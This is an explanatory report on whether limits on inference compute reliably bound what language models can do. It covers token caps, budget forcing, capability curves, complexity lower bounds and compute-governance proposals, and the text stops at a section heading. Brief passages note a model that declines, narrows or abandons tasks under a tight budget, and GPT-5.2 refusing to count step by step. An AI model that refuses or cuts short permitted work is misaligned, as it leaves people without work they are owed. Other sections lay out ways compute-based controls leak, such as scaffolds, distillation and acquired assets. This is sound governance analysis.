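# Whether capping inference compute reliably caps what a language model can do

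## What an inference cap limits, and what would make it reliable

A large language model continues a text, such as a question or a half-written computer program, by adding one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, roughly a short word or part of one. Developers train the model once, in a long and expensive process. Running the trained model on a task takes additional computation, called inference compute or test-time compute. The same model can usually do more when it can use more inference compute.

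An inference cap, or per-task cap, is a fixed limit on the inference compute a system may use on one task. People would like the cap to limit ability too, because that would make a general system restricted to bounded tasks safer. Whether it does depends first on how models use their compute and on how the cap works in practice.

### Where the compute goes

Each new token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, because the software stores its intermediate results for the earlier text instead of processing that text again. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) gives a formula for this amount, in which only the step that relates the new token to the earlier text grows as the text gets longer. A limit on tokens is therefore roughly a limit on computation.

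A model can use extra tokens to reason for longer. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) defines a reasoning model as one that writes out an intermediate response, working through the task step by step. The tokens in this intermediate response are called reasoning tokens. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them per response, depending on the problem's complexity.

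Extra tokens can also go toward more attempts. A system might run the model sixteen times on one problem and return the most common answer, or the one picked by a verifier, which is anything that tells good answers from bad ones, such as a unit test or a scoring model. One long attempt uses compute serially, and several independent attempts use it in parallel. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds search over partial answers, in which the system scores unfinished attempts, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. A single attempt that starts from a misconception can recover only if the model revises it, while a search may drop the one branch that led to the right answer.

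Agents are models that software runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Every step adds tokens, both for the model's request and for the tool output it has to read. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that an agent can use more compute to read more files, run more tests and double-check more, as well as to reason for longer.

The same cap of 64,000 tokens could allow one very long chain of reasoning, sixteen attempts of 4,000 tokens each, or an agent's run of a few dozen short steps.

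### How developers apply a cap

The crudest way to cap inference compute is to cut the run off. The output limit that OpenAI lets developers set counts reasoning and visible text together, and a run that reaches it stops, sometimes before producing any visible answer. OpenAI suggests that developers starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer.

How often a model hits its token cap varies widely by task. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, under caps from about 2,000 to about 64,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, 95% of its runs on AIME (a hard American school mathematics competition) hit the cap, compared with 67% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). At 64,000 tokens, those shares fell to 7% and zero, but 45% of runs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, were still unfinished.

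*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a gentler method, budget forcing, which can make the model answer early. When the reasoning reaches its limit, the software inserts the marker that normally closes the reasoning stage, optionally followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model then writes the best answer it has. The software can also prolong the reasoning by blocking the closing marker and adding the word "Wait". This raised the s1 model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, but the exam has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to two of them, and prolonging the reasoning further brought little improvement.

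Stating the limit in the prompt works much less well. In Muennighoff and colleagues' evaluation runs, the model kept to a stated limit 40% of the time, compared with 100% with forcing, because it could not reliably count tokens. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. Zavidnyi and colleagues also found that models not trained on budgets in the prompt largely ignore them.

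Many current models are trained to respond to a reasoning effort setting, which makes them use more or less computation on a task. OpenAI offers values from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts them all, and Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels from "low" to "max". Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", because at a low level the model still reasons about hard enough problems, only less than it would at a higher level. An effort setting therefore changes how much computation a model typically uses but does not guarantee a maximum.

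A token cap during training can also unintentionally teach a model to use fewer tokens after the cap is lifted. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a cap of about 4,000 tokens per attempt and gave no reward to attempts that ran out of tokens. When they then allowed the trained model 64,000 tokens on AIME, it used about 5,000 on average, compared with about 27,000 for the original model.

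For agents, the natural unit to cap is the whole run. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a total token allowance that covers reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text. The software inserts a running countdown into the text the model reads. This budget is also advisory, so the model may overshoot it to finish an action, and only a separate limit on each request stops the output. A budget far too small for the job can lead the model to decline the task, narrow it sharply or stop early with a partial result.

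### Same cap, different score

Two people can run the same model under the same cap and get very different scores if one cuts the run off and the other leaves room for an answer.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, show how far. They tested Qwen3-8B, a model that can either reason first or answer directly, on the 1,319 school-level word problems of the GSM8K benchmark with a cap of 512 tokens. Answering directly, the model scored 93.1% and used about 152 tokens per problem. Reasoning first, it scored 56.9%. The reason is mostly that reasoning and answer share one allowance, so a long chain of reasoning leaves no room for the answer. Nie and colleagues split the score into two parts:

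accuracy = F × (accuracy of finished runs) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of cut-off runs)

At 512 tokens, F, the share of runs that finish within the cap, was 37.4%. Finished runs were right 99.0% of the time and cut-off runs 31.8%, so overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. Some of the gap between 99.0 and 31.8 probably reflects easy problems finishing early. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model in the same family scored only 18.4% when it reasoned first, because its reasoning ran longer and almost none of its runs finished. It reached 95.5% when it answered directly, so the 18.4% score alone would make it look far weaker than it is.

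Forcing an answer recovers some of the loss, but how much depends on whether the run lacked only a written answer or also the reasoning needed to reach it. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced Qwen3.5-4B to answer at about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose by 56.2 percentage points. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would supply perhaps 25 of those points. On AIME, where the answer is a number and guessing rarely works, the gain was 8.9 points because the model also lacked the reasoning.

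The effect of a cap also depends on which model turns the unfinished reasoning into an answer. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, stopped seven models after 1,500 tokens on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The models averaged 71.7% when forced to answer at that point. The average was 75.8% when Jev, a cheap model that picks among given options without writing any text, chose the answer after reading the end of the same reasoning. Much of that accuracy may come from Jev's own knowledge, since it scored 68.0% from the questions alone. Using Jev also cost slightly less in total than forcing the models to answer.

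Comparisons of this kind are hard to interpret unless the total token budget is the same in each condition. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports that ending the reasoning at 512 tokens and then leaving room to answer reduced cut-offs and produced more readable answers in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task. But the total budget also rose from 512 to 2,012 tokens, so the result cannot separate the effect of forcing the reasoning to end from the effect of the larger budget.

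Agents show a similar effect with tool calls instead of tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited the number of searches and page visits a web-search agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could make. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, raising the limit from 10 calls per tool to 100 raised the agent's accuracy only from 10.3% to 12.6%. On average, it made about 14 of the 100 searches it was allowed. When the agent was continually shown its remaining budget, its accuracy was 12.8% at the limit of 10 and 14.6% at the limit of 100. These differences are small, but they were in the same direction across three models and three benchmarks. Agents can also spend too much. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found that leading agents were consistently over-optimistic about the budget they still needed and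 kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to complete.

A score at a given cap therefore depends on both the model and the procedure for using it. An evaluator who picks a poor procedure will underestimate what the model could do with the same compute and a better one.

### The capability curve

One score at one cap gives little idea of what a different cap would do. For that, researchers draw a capability curve: a model's performance on a set of tasks, plotted against the inference compute it may spend. Hariri and colleagues define it, in slightly simplified notation, as

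G(B) = E[U(x, o)]

where B is the budget, x is a task, o is the output that the system returns within the budget, and U is the score that this output earns. E stands for the average over tasks and over the randomness in the model's sampling. A run that stops without a readable answer still counts, as an invalid one. Nothing in the definition requires the curve to rise.

The ceiling at budget B is the highest G(B) that any method of using the system can reach. It cannot fall as B grows, because a method can leave part of its budget unspent. Any single measured curve is only a lower bound on this ceiling.

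Most capability curves plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than equal additions. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens is therefore as wide as the step from 16,000 to 32,000. The invented scores below show why this matters.

| Tokens allowed | System A, % correct | System B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 50 |
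| 4,000 | 40 | 65 |
| 8,000 | 50 | 69 |
| 16,000 | 60 | 70 |
| 32,000 | 70 | 70 |

System A gains 10 points with every doubling of tokens, so its scores form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The first 10 points took 1,000 extra tokens and the last 10 took 16,000, so on an ordinary axis the same scores would curve and seem to level off. System B reaches a plateau, where more compute adds almost nothing. Halving the cap from 32,000 tokens lowers A's score by 10 points and leaves B's unchanged. For B, any cap above about 8,000 tokens is hardly a restriction.

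Real curves include both kinds, and some fall in between. As Zavidnyi and colleagues repeatedly doubled the cap on Qwen3.5-4B from about 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, its AIME accuracy went from 0.0% to 0.3%, 9.2%, 34.2%, 65.4% and 78.8%. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, forced answers averaged 53.4% with no reasoning, 75.0% at 4,000 tokens and 77.1% at 64,000, so the last sixteenfold increase added about two points. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces one of the best-known examples, OpenAI's 2024 chart of o1's AIME accuracy against inference compute on a logarithmic axis.

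In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown argued that benchmarks that report a single number obscure both capability and trends that matter for safety. He proposed evaluating models by such curves instead. The model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a 4,000-token cap is a good example of how misleading a score at one budget can be. It beat the original model by 34.8 points on AIME when both had 4,000 tokens, but trailed it by 30.2 points when both had 64,000.

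### Four tests of a reliable ceiling

An evaluator might test a system at some inference cap, find that it cannot do a certain dangerous or difficult task, and conclude that nobody who stays within the cap can make it do that task. This conclusion is safe only if four conditions hold, at least approximately.

For an inference cap to be reliable, more compute should not lower performance. If it does, the score at the cap is not an upper bound even on performance below the cap. There is some reason to worry about this, because the s1 model fell into repetitive loops when it was blocked too many times from ending its reasoning.

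For a cap to be reliable, the limit it sets should not depend much on how the system uses its budget. On GSM8K, the same model with the same 512-token cap scored 93.1% when run one way and 56.9% when run another. Both methods were ordinary, so it is unclear how much a cleverer one would add.

A single cap cannot serve a general system unless its limit also holds across kinds of task, and a cap that seriously restricts a model in one field may barely affect it in another. Wang and colleagues found that capping models at 1,500 tokens and forcing an answer lowered scores by 15.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, compared with letting the models finish, but by only 1.0 point on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

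Finally, a reliable cap should keep limiting capability to the same level even as models and methods improve. Anthropic tells developers that lower effort settings on its Claude Fable 5 model often outperform the second-highest setting on earlier models. Effort levels do not correspond to fixed numbers of tokens, and Anthropic recalibrates them between some models, so this is not an exact comparison at equal compute. But it suggests that a budget chosen to limit one year's model could let the next year's model do more.

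## The view that a compute cap is a real ceiling

*Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would match or surpass human experts across the board. Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wants governments to restrain AI by limiting computation. The essay's chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes two hard limits. The total compute behind any output of an AI model could not exceed 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that hardware performs. A running system could not compute faster than 10^20 FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

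The second limit exists because a limit on training alone would not restrict how fast a trained model runs or how many copies run at once. In an earlier version of the essay, *Close the Gates* (2023), Aguirre compares a person in charge of a very fast AI to a chief executive whose staff works at 100 times the executive's speed. The executive may still give orders but can no longer follow what the company is doing. He adds that many highly capable systems running in parallel at high speed would probably amount to a superintelligence.

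That version estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does, and its example set the inference limit at 10^16 FLOP/s, close to human speed. The 2025 limit is ten thousand times higher. Under it, a system of the same size could run at ten thousand times human speed, or as ten thousand copies at human speed. The later limit may still stop a much larger system, but it no longer keeps AI at a pace people can follow.

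### What Aguirre's limits count

The counting rules in the essay's *Appendixes* work backwards from an output. They include every digital computation whose result could have changed that output: running the model, training it, preparing its data, and running any other model that fed into it. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, the large model's training counts too.

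The inference rate is the compute used to produce an output, divided by the time since the previous output. For one model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the whole computer cluster it runs on. The limit applies to a complete system of connected networks and other software, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting an agent into several smaller models.

A rate limit does not cap the compute used on a task, because a system that works for longer gets more. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a system uses 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in an hour and about 6 × 10^25 in a week. The 10^27 limit comes closer to a per-task cap, since it counts both the training and the inference behind an output. A model that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train would have 10^26 left for inference, enough for about twelve days at full speed, so the limit would hardly matter for shorter tasks.

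Aguirre calls total compute a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, but prefers it because regulators can measure and verify it. He does not claim that capability stops at either limit. He thinks the two limits together would likely prevent a runaway superintelligence, but doubts they would prevent a socially disruptive AGI unless they were quite low. He also thinks better algorithms may force regulators to lower the limits.

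A plateau in a capability curve does not prove that a compute cap is a real ceiling either, because a better method might raise the plateau. Showing that a cap makes some achievement impossible, or nearly so, requires a mathematical argument. One such argument concerns repeated attempts, and another concerns the number of steps needed to solve a problem.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a frozen model, meaning one that nobody trains any further, solves a task with probability p in a single attempt. If it makes N independent attempts, then

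chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ N × p

A compute cap limits how many attempts a model can make at a task. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. A 64,000-token cap allows sixteen attempts of 4,000 tokens each, so the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 16 in a million. To have an even chance of at least one success, the model would need about 693,000 independent attempts, or 2.8 billion tokens, which is more than 40,000 times the cap.

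A verifier cannot beat this bound. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training models to imitate best-of-N sampling, in which a scoring model picks the best of N answers, derives the exact probability that this procedure returns a particular answer y:

P(y) = π(y) × a^(N−1) × [1 + (b/a) + (b/a)^2 + ... + (b/a)^(N−1)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y in one attempt, a is the probability that another attempt scores no higher than y, and b is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Neither a nor b/a can exceed one, so the bracket is at most N and the whole product is at most N × π(y). If the scoring model always ranks y above everything else, the formula reduces to the expression above, 1 − (1 − π(y))^N. A worse scoring model can only lower the probability of returning y.

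The attempts do not have to be independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even when the events are correlated. But p must stay the same from one attempt to the next. An agent that reads the error message from its first failure has information on its second attempt that it lacked on the first, so its p may be much higher. Further training or a better prompt can also raise p.

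Someone also has to know p, which is difficult when it is tiny. An evaluator who sees 1,000 failures in a row can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.3%. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds could then be almost 5%. To show with the same confidence that p is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million failures in a row. If p is not tiny, the bound soon stops excluding anything. With p at 1%, N × p reaches one at 100 attempts, while the actual chance of at least one success is 63%.

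More importantly, the bound does not cover longer reasoning, which changes p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In Zavidnyi and colleagues' AIME tests, p was 0.3% at about 4,000 tokens, so sixteen such attempts could solve at most 4.8% of the problems on average. The same model solved 78.8% with one run of up to 64,000 tokens. Forcing an answer at 4,000 tokens raised p to about 9%, and sixteen times that is more than 100%, so the bound would then rule nothing out.

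An evaluator who wants to apply N × p to every way of spending a budget therefore needs p for attempts of every length the cap allows, including one that uses the whole budget. The argument shows that repeating a hopeless method will not make it work, but it cannot show that a longer attempt is hopeless.

### Problems that need a minimum number of steps

The argument about steps does apply to longer reasoning. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so each pass takes the same number of sequential steps however hard the question is. To take more steps, the model has to generate a token and use it as input to another pass. A cap on tokens therefore limits the number of sequential steps, and some problems may need more than the cap allows.

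*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step computation. It proves that, for an input of n tokens, a transformer that writes t reasoning tokens can do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps, but nothing that requires more than roughly t² + n² Turing machine steps. The table shows what this means for different numbers of reasoning tokens.

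| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what a circuit of fixed depth can compute |
| About log n | Slightly more, but still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Anything that needs one pass over the input with a fixed amount of memory, and no problem that takes much more than n² time |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

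The results about what a transformer can do assume a slightly modified design, and some of the results about what it cannot do rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved when the paper appeared. With no limit on reasoning, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). So when a problem is out of reach of every transformer, the limit on reasoning steps is the reason, though a particular trained model may fall well short of the best possible one.

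*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) describes a general way to derive a minimum length for a chain of thought. Suppose that every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) time on an input of length n, and that one pass through the transformer takes about n² operations. Then the chain must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. If it were shorter, running the transformer would itself be a faster algorithm, which contradicts the assumption. So some problems need arbitrarily long chains. NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems, cannot be solved with chains of polynomial length unless P = NP.

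This conclusion is strong, but it gives hardly any usable numbers. Tomlinson and colleagues note that researchers have proven almost no minimum running times for specific problems beyond the time needed to read the input, and dividing that time by n² leaves no meaningful bound. Useful bounds therefore need a direct proof for each problem.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, gave such proofs for four problems. The simplest is parity, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. The proofs assume an idealised transformer in which each attention head, the component that looks back at earlier text, reads exactly one position at a time. They show that if the chain grows more slowly than the input, fixing some of the bits determines everything the heads read, and therefore the answer, while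 many other bits can still vary. Changing any one of those other bits flips the parity, so a short chain must sometimes give the wrong answer. In this model, multiplication, finding a median and finding a route through a network also need chains at least proportional to the input's length.

They then trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and left out some of the reasoning steps. The models still succeeded when they wrote about one step in three, but not when they wrote far fewer.

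Tomlinson and colleagues reached the same linear minimum with a different method, limiting how much information can flow through the model as it produces each token. The problems they studied were deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers in a list that satisfy an equation with the last one, and checking whether a route exists through a network.

They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on inputs of size 5 to 101, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" cases at each size. With reasoning switched off, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, the model was almost perfect at every level, and its token use grew roughly in line with the input. When they made it reason in its visible answer instead, limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A limit of 200 words was enough for near-perfect scores on the list and network problems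 at the largest size, but on the counting problem the model often refused to count step by step and did badly. Since 200 words is far fewer than the model used when it reasoned freely, a model's usual token count is a poor guide to the fewest it needs.

Both sets of proofs concern models that must be right on every input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses average accuracy, and its result holds for every transformer, however it was trained. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a fixed-depth computation can reach on it, which is narrower than the best performance within a given cap. A transformer that runs a constant number of times is a fixed-depth computation, so it cannot exceed that accuracy. The result therefore doesn't require a frozen model, at least for long enough inputs.

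Their main test comes closer than most experiments to showing a hard ceiling. A model read a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and had to work out the result of applying them in order. Small transformers that learned to write the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased these running results before the model answered, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as random guessing. They also trained models to write other fixed numbers of steps, but only models that wrote one step per rearrangement solved the task.

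### How much the step argument rules out

These limits hold but are loose at the input sizes people care about. If the minimum number of reasoning tokens is proportional to the input, a thousand items require on the order of a thousand tokens, well under a cap of 64,000. The cap would start to bind at tens of thousands of items, when reading the input would itself use a similar number of tokens. The theorem by He and colleagues applies only above an input length that depends on the model. In their experiments, deeper networks handled longer lists before they needed a chain. Under a fixed cap, a model must eventually fail on such tasks as the input grows, but a larger model can handle longer inputs before it fails.

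The proofs also cover tasks with a clear measure of size. Tomlinson and colleagues note that many widely used benchmarks have none. For example, finding a security flaw in a program may take a long search or one good idea, and the program's length does not determine which.

Another assumption is that the transformer does all the computation itself. Tomlinson and colleagues say their theoretical model leaves out tools. A language model that can run code can count the ones in a million bits with a short program, and a program for a billion bits is hardly longer. The computation still happens, but on an ordinary processor, which a token cap does not cover.

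Aguirre would count it, because his totals include other software that contributes to an output. He would also count earlier work by the model's developers, such as training the model on solved examples. In this form the argument covers any method. If a problem takes more operations than the cap allows, no system within the cap can solve it from scratch. For example, a 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Even if each guess took a single operation, a system that used all 10^27 operations on guessing would find the right key with a probability of about three in a trillion. This is the N × p bound with a known p. It holds only while guessing is the best method available, because a system that found a flaw in the cipher would no longer need to guess.

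## The view that a compute cap leaks

Aguirre's limits would cover both training and inference, but existing laws mostly set thresholds for training compute. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Most arguments that compute caps leak are criticisms of training thresholds like these.

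### How inference gets around a training threshold

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The example fits a rule of thumb in the essay's first version, which Forethought published in February 2025:

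effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the model in the example comes out at 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 27.

Running a model this way all the time would be very expensive, but a user could run just a few important tasks with 100,000 times the normal compute. Ord thinks this could make some kinds of misuse easier, because someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a handful of tasks.

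Ord also gives a reason to doubt that the rule holds for such large factors. Current methods of using more inference often reach a plateau that takes substantial research to get past. But the plateau can move to higher levels of compute, as OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training thresholds. By October he thought it complicated the thresholds but that regulators need not abandon them, because the most capable models would probably still be ones with a lot of training.

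### Gains from outside the base model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, extend the argument beyond inference in *Position*. They describe three "non-model gains", their term for improvements that do not come from a better base model.

Inference gain comes from using more compute at run time. One example is recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly merges its own attempts at a problem into new ones. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. In another example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

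Systems gain comes from what developers build around a model or add to it for a narrow purpose, such as tools, elaborate prompts, specialised fine-tuning and scaffolds (software that manages a model's memory and controls how it uses its compute). Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first agent built on a language model to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Goemans and colleagues say that most such systems do not advance the frontier of capability. But a good scaffold costs little compared with a training run, and anyone can copy it once the recipe is public.

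Asset gain comes from giving a model something its developers never had, such as classified data or restricted equipment. Their hypothetical example is a government that runs a model with classified protocols for making weapons. They say the size of such gains is very hard to estimate, but they cite earlier research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training.

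An inference cap would do little to stop a system from gaining assets such as governments' decryption keys. A cap can stop a system from guessing a 128-bit key, but a system with access to the key can read it in a few dozen tokens.

Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the base model still limits what scaffolds and extra inference can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. The researchers reply that gains made outside the base model let more people reach dangerous capabilities, even if the most capable systems still have the best base models. This is a good reason to worry about who can misuse AI, but it does not show that scaffolds and extra inference can raise a weak model to any level of capability.

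### Three gaps in rules based on training

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 ICML paper, sets out three gaps in rules that assume training determines capability.

The first is threshold decoupling, in which a developer trains a model below the regulatory limit and then uses heavy inference to bring it up to the frontier, avoiding the extra scrutiny. The example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the performance that OpenAI reported for o1. But this comparison does not show that heavy inference made up for less training, because both models reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

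Evaluation staleness arises when a developer tests a model at one inference budget and someone later runs it at a higher one. Caparelli Piochi notes that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times their size running at standard settings. The proposed remedy is to test for dangerous capabilities at the highest budget the deployed model will have. An inference cap would help by giving evaluators a definite budget to test.

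The remaining gap is reasoning opacity. Outside auditors often cannot see a model's reasoning, and the reasoning they can see may not reflect what determined the answer. This gap matters less for a cap, though auditors who cannot see the reasoning must rely on the provider to report its length.

### Why an inference cap is different

In both Ord's example and threshold decoupling, extra inference gets around a limit on training. If 10,000 times more inference makes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27, a cap that prevents the extra inference limits the model's performance. Evidence that inference raises capability is therefore a reason to expect an inference cap to work.

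An inference cap leaks only if something else can make up for the lost inference. More training might, because Ord's trade between training and inference works in both directions. In his example, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP does with ordinary inference what the smaller model needs 10,000 times as much inference to do, so a cap that stops the smaller model may not stop the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found this pattern in public benchmark results, where models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any compute measure of performance include inference, because training and inference trade off. For the same reason, a measure that counts only inference is incomplete.

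### Training in place of inference

A developer can also use inference during training to reduce the inference a model needs later. In this process, called distillation, a model learns to imitate the output of a stronger or slower system. Caparelli Piochi leaves distillation out of scope, but it matters more for an inference cap than any of the three gaps.

Ord's main example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its neural network took a board position and estimated which moves were good and who was winning. A search program called the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The network started from random play. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves that the search chose, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated this over 29 million games. With search, the final program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without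 search, it still reached 3,055, the level of a professional player.

By the usual Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero's network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the version with search. A cap that ruled out search would therefore have held AlphaGo Zero far below its best, but it would still have been a serious opponent for a professional player. Ord was unsure whether repeated distillation would work for language models, and noted in October 2025 that no lab had yet been seen to do it successfully.

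Simpler forms of distillation do work for language models. *ConPress* (2026) trained models to answer single questions with the shorter reasoning they use when several questions share a prompt, which cut token use by 45% and raised average accuracy by 0.9 points. Distillation can also reduce the compute needed per token. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so under the same FLOP cap DistilBERT could process about two-thirds more text than BERT.

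In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested how far training can replace repeated calls to a model, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. In their largest set-up, 64 calls each attempted the problem, 16 more each combined four of the attempts, four more combined those results, and a last call wrote the final answer. These 85 calls reached 43.6% accuracy, compared with about 31% for a single call.

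They then trained the same model on transcripts of successful runs, so that it would write out the whole process in one call. Its accuracy levelled off near 36%, which captured less than half of the gain from using many calls. Training more of the model's weights made little difference. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way did better than the small model with all its calls, probably in part because it was better to begin with. Counting calls also overstates the compute saved, because the trained models write out attempts as well as the final answer.

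Gai and colleagues also prove, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that training cannot always replace calls to the model. Their example is finding a route through a network, which, as noted earlier, a transformer cannot do if its chain of thought grows only as log n. A simple scaffold can find a route by querying the model about one link at a time, but it may need up to a million calls for a network of a thousand points.

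Training can therefore make up for some lost inference compute, especially when the developer can also use a larger model, but it cannot replace the minimum number of steps that some tasks need.

### Better scaffolds in place of inference

A better scaffold can raise what a model achieves under the same cap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, had a coding agent improve a scaffold for Qwen3-8B on questions that require two searches. Every version of the scaffold was limited to four model calls and two searches. One question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 runs. An improved scaffold searched for the name from the first search, found the page in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

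This is a clear leak. An evaluator who saw 128 failures in a row might reasonably have concluded that the model could not answer the question at that budget. The bound on repeated attempts would not have helped, because the new scaffold changed each attempt's chance of success.

The gains were more limited over whole benchmarks. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, Kim and colleagues compared improved scaffolds at medium reasoning effort with the original scaffold at high effort. Given 128 attempts per task, the original scaffold solved 82.5% of the hard tasks at least once at medium effort and 92.1% at high effort. The improved scaffolds solved 88.9% to 92.1% at medium effort, closing most or all of the gap but never exceeding the high-effort result.

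In *MLExpert* (2026), a model wrote scaffolds that helped GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, solve AIME problems with at most ten calls per problem. After the model was trained further, its best scaffold scored 43.7% on exams from years it had not practised on, up from 38.1%, and used 8.4 calls per problem, up from 3.5. Part of the gain therefore came from using more inference under the same cap.

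In many scaffold comparisons, the scaffolds that score higher also use more compute. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that, on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the scaffolds ranked in the same order by score and by cost. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, one specialised scaffold used 3.44 times as many tokens as Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code. A cap on total tokens would stop some of these gains, but a cap on each call might stop none.

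How much scaffolds matter for current models is also unclear. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o's score on software tasks ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. For recent Claude and Gemini models, the companies' own scaffolds beat the best open ones by only 2% to 4%. But *ISO-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can speed up the software that runs AI models, found large differences for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one codebase, it succeeded on 46.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 28.2% in the TRAE scaffold. On another, it succeeded on 26.7% in Claude Code and 80.0% in TRAE.

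### Splitting one task into many

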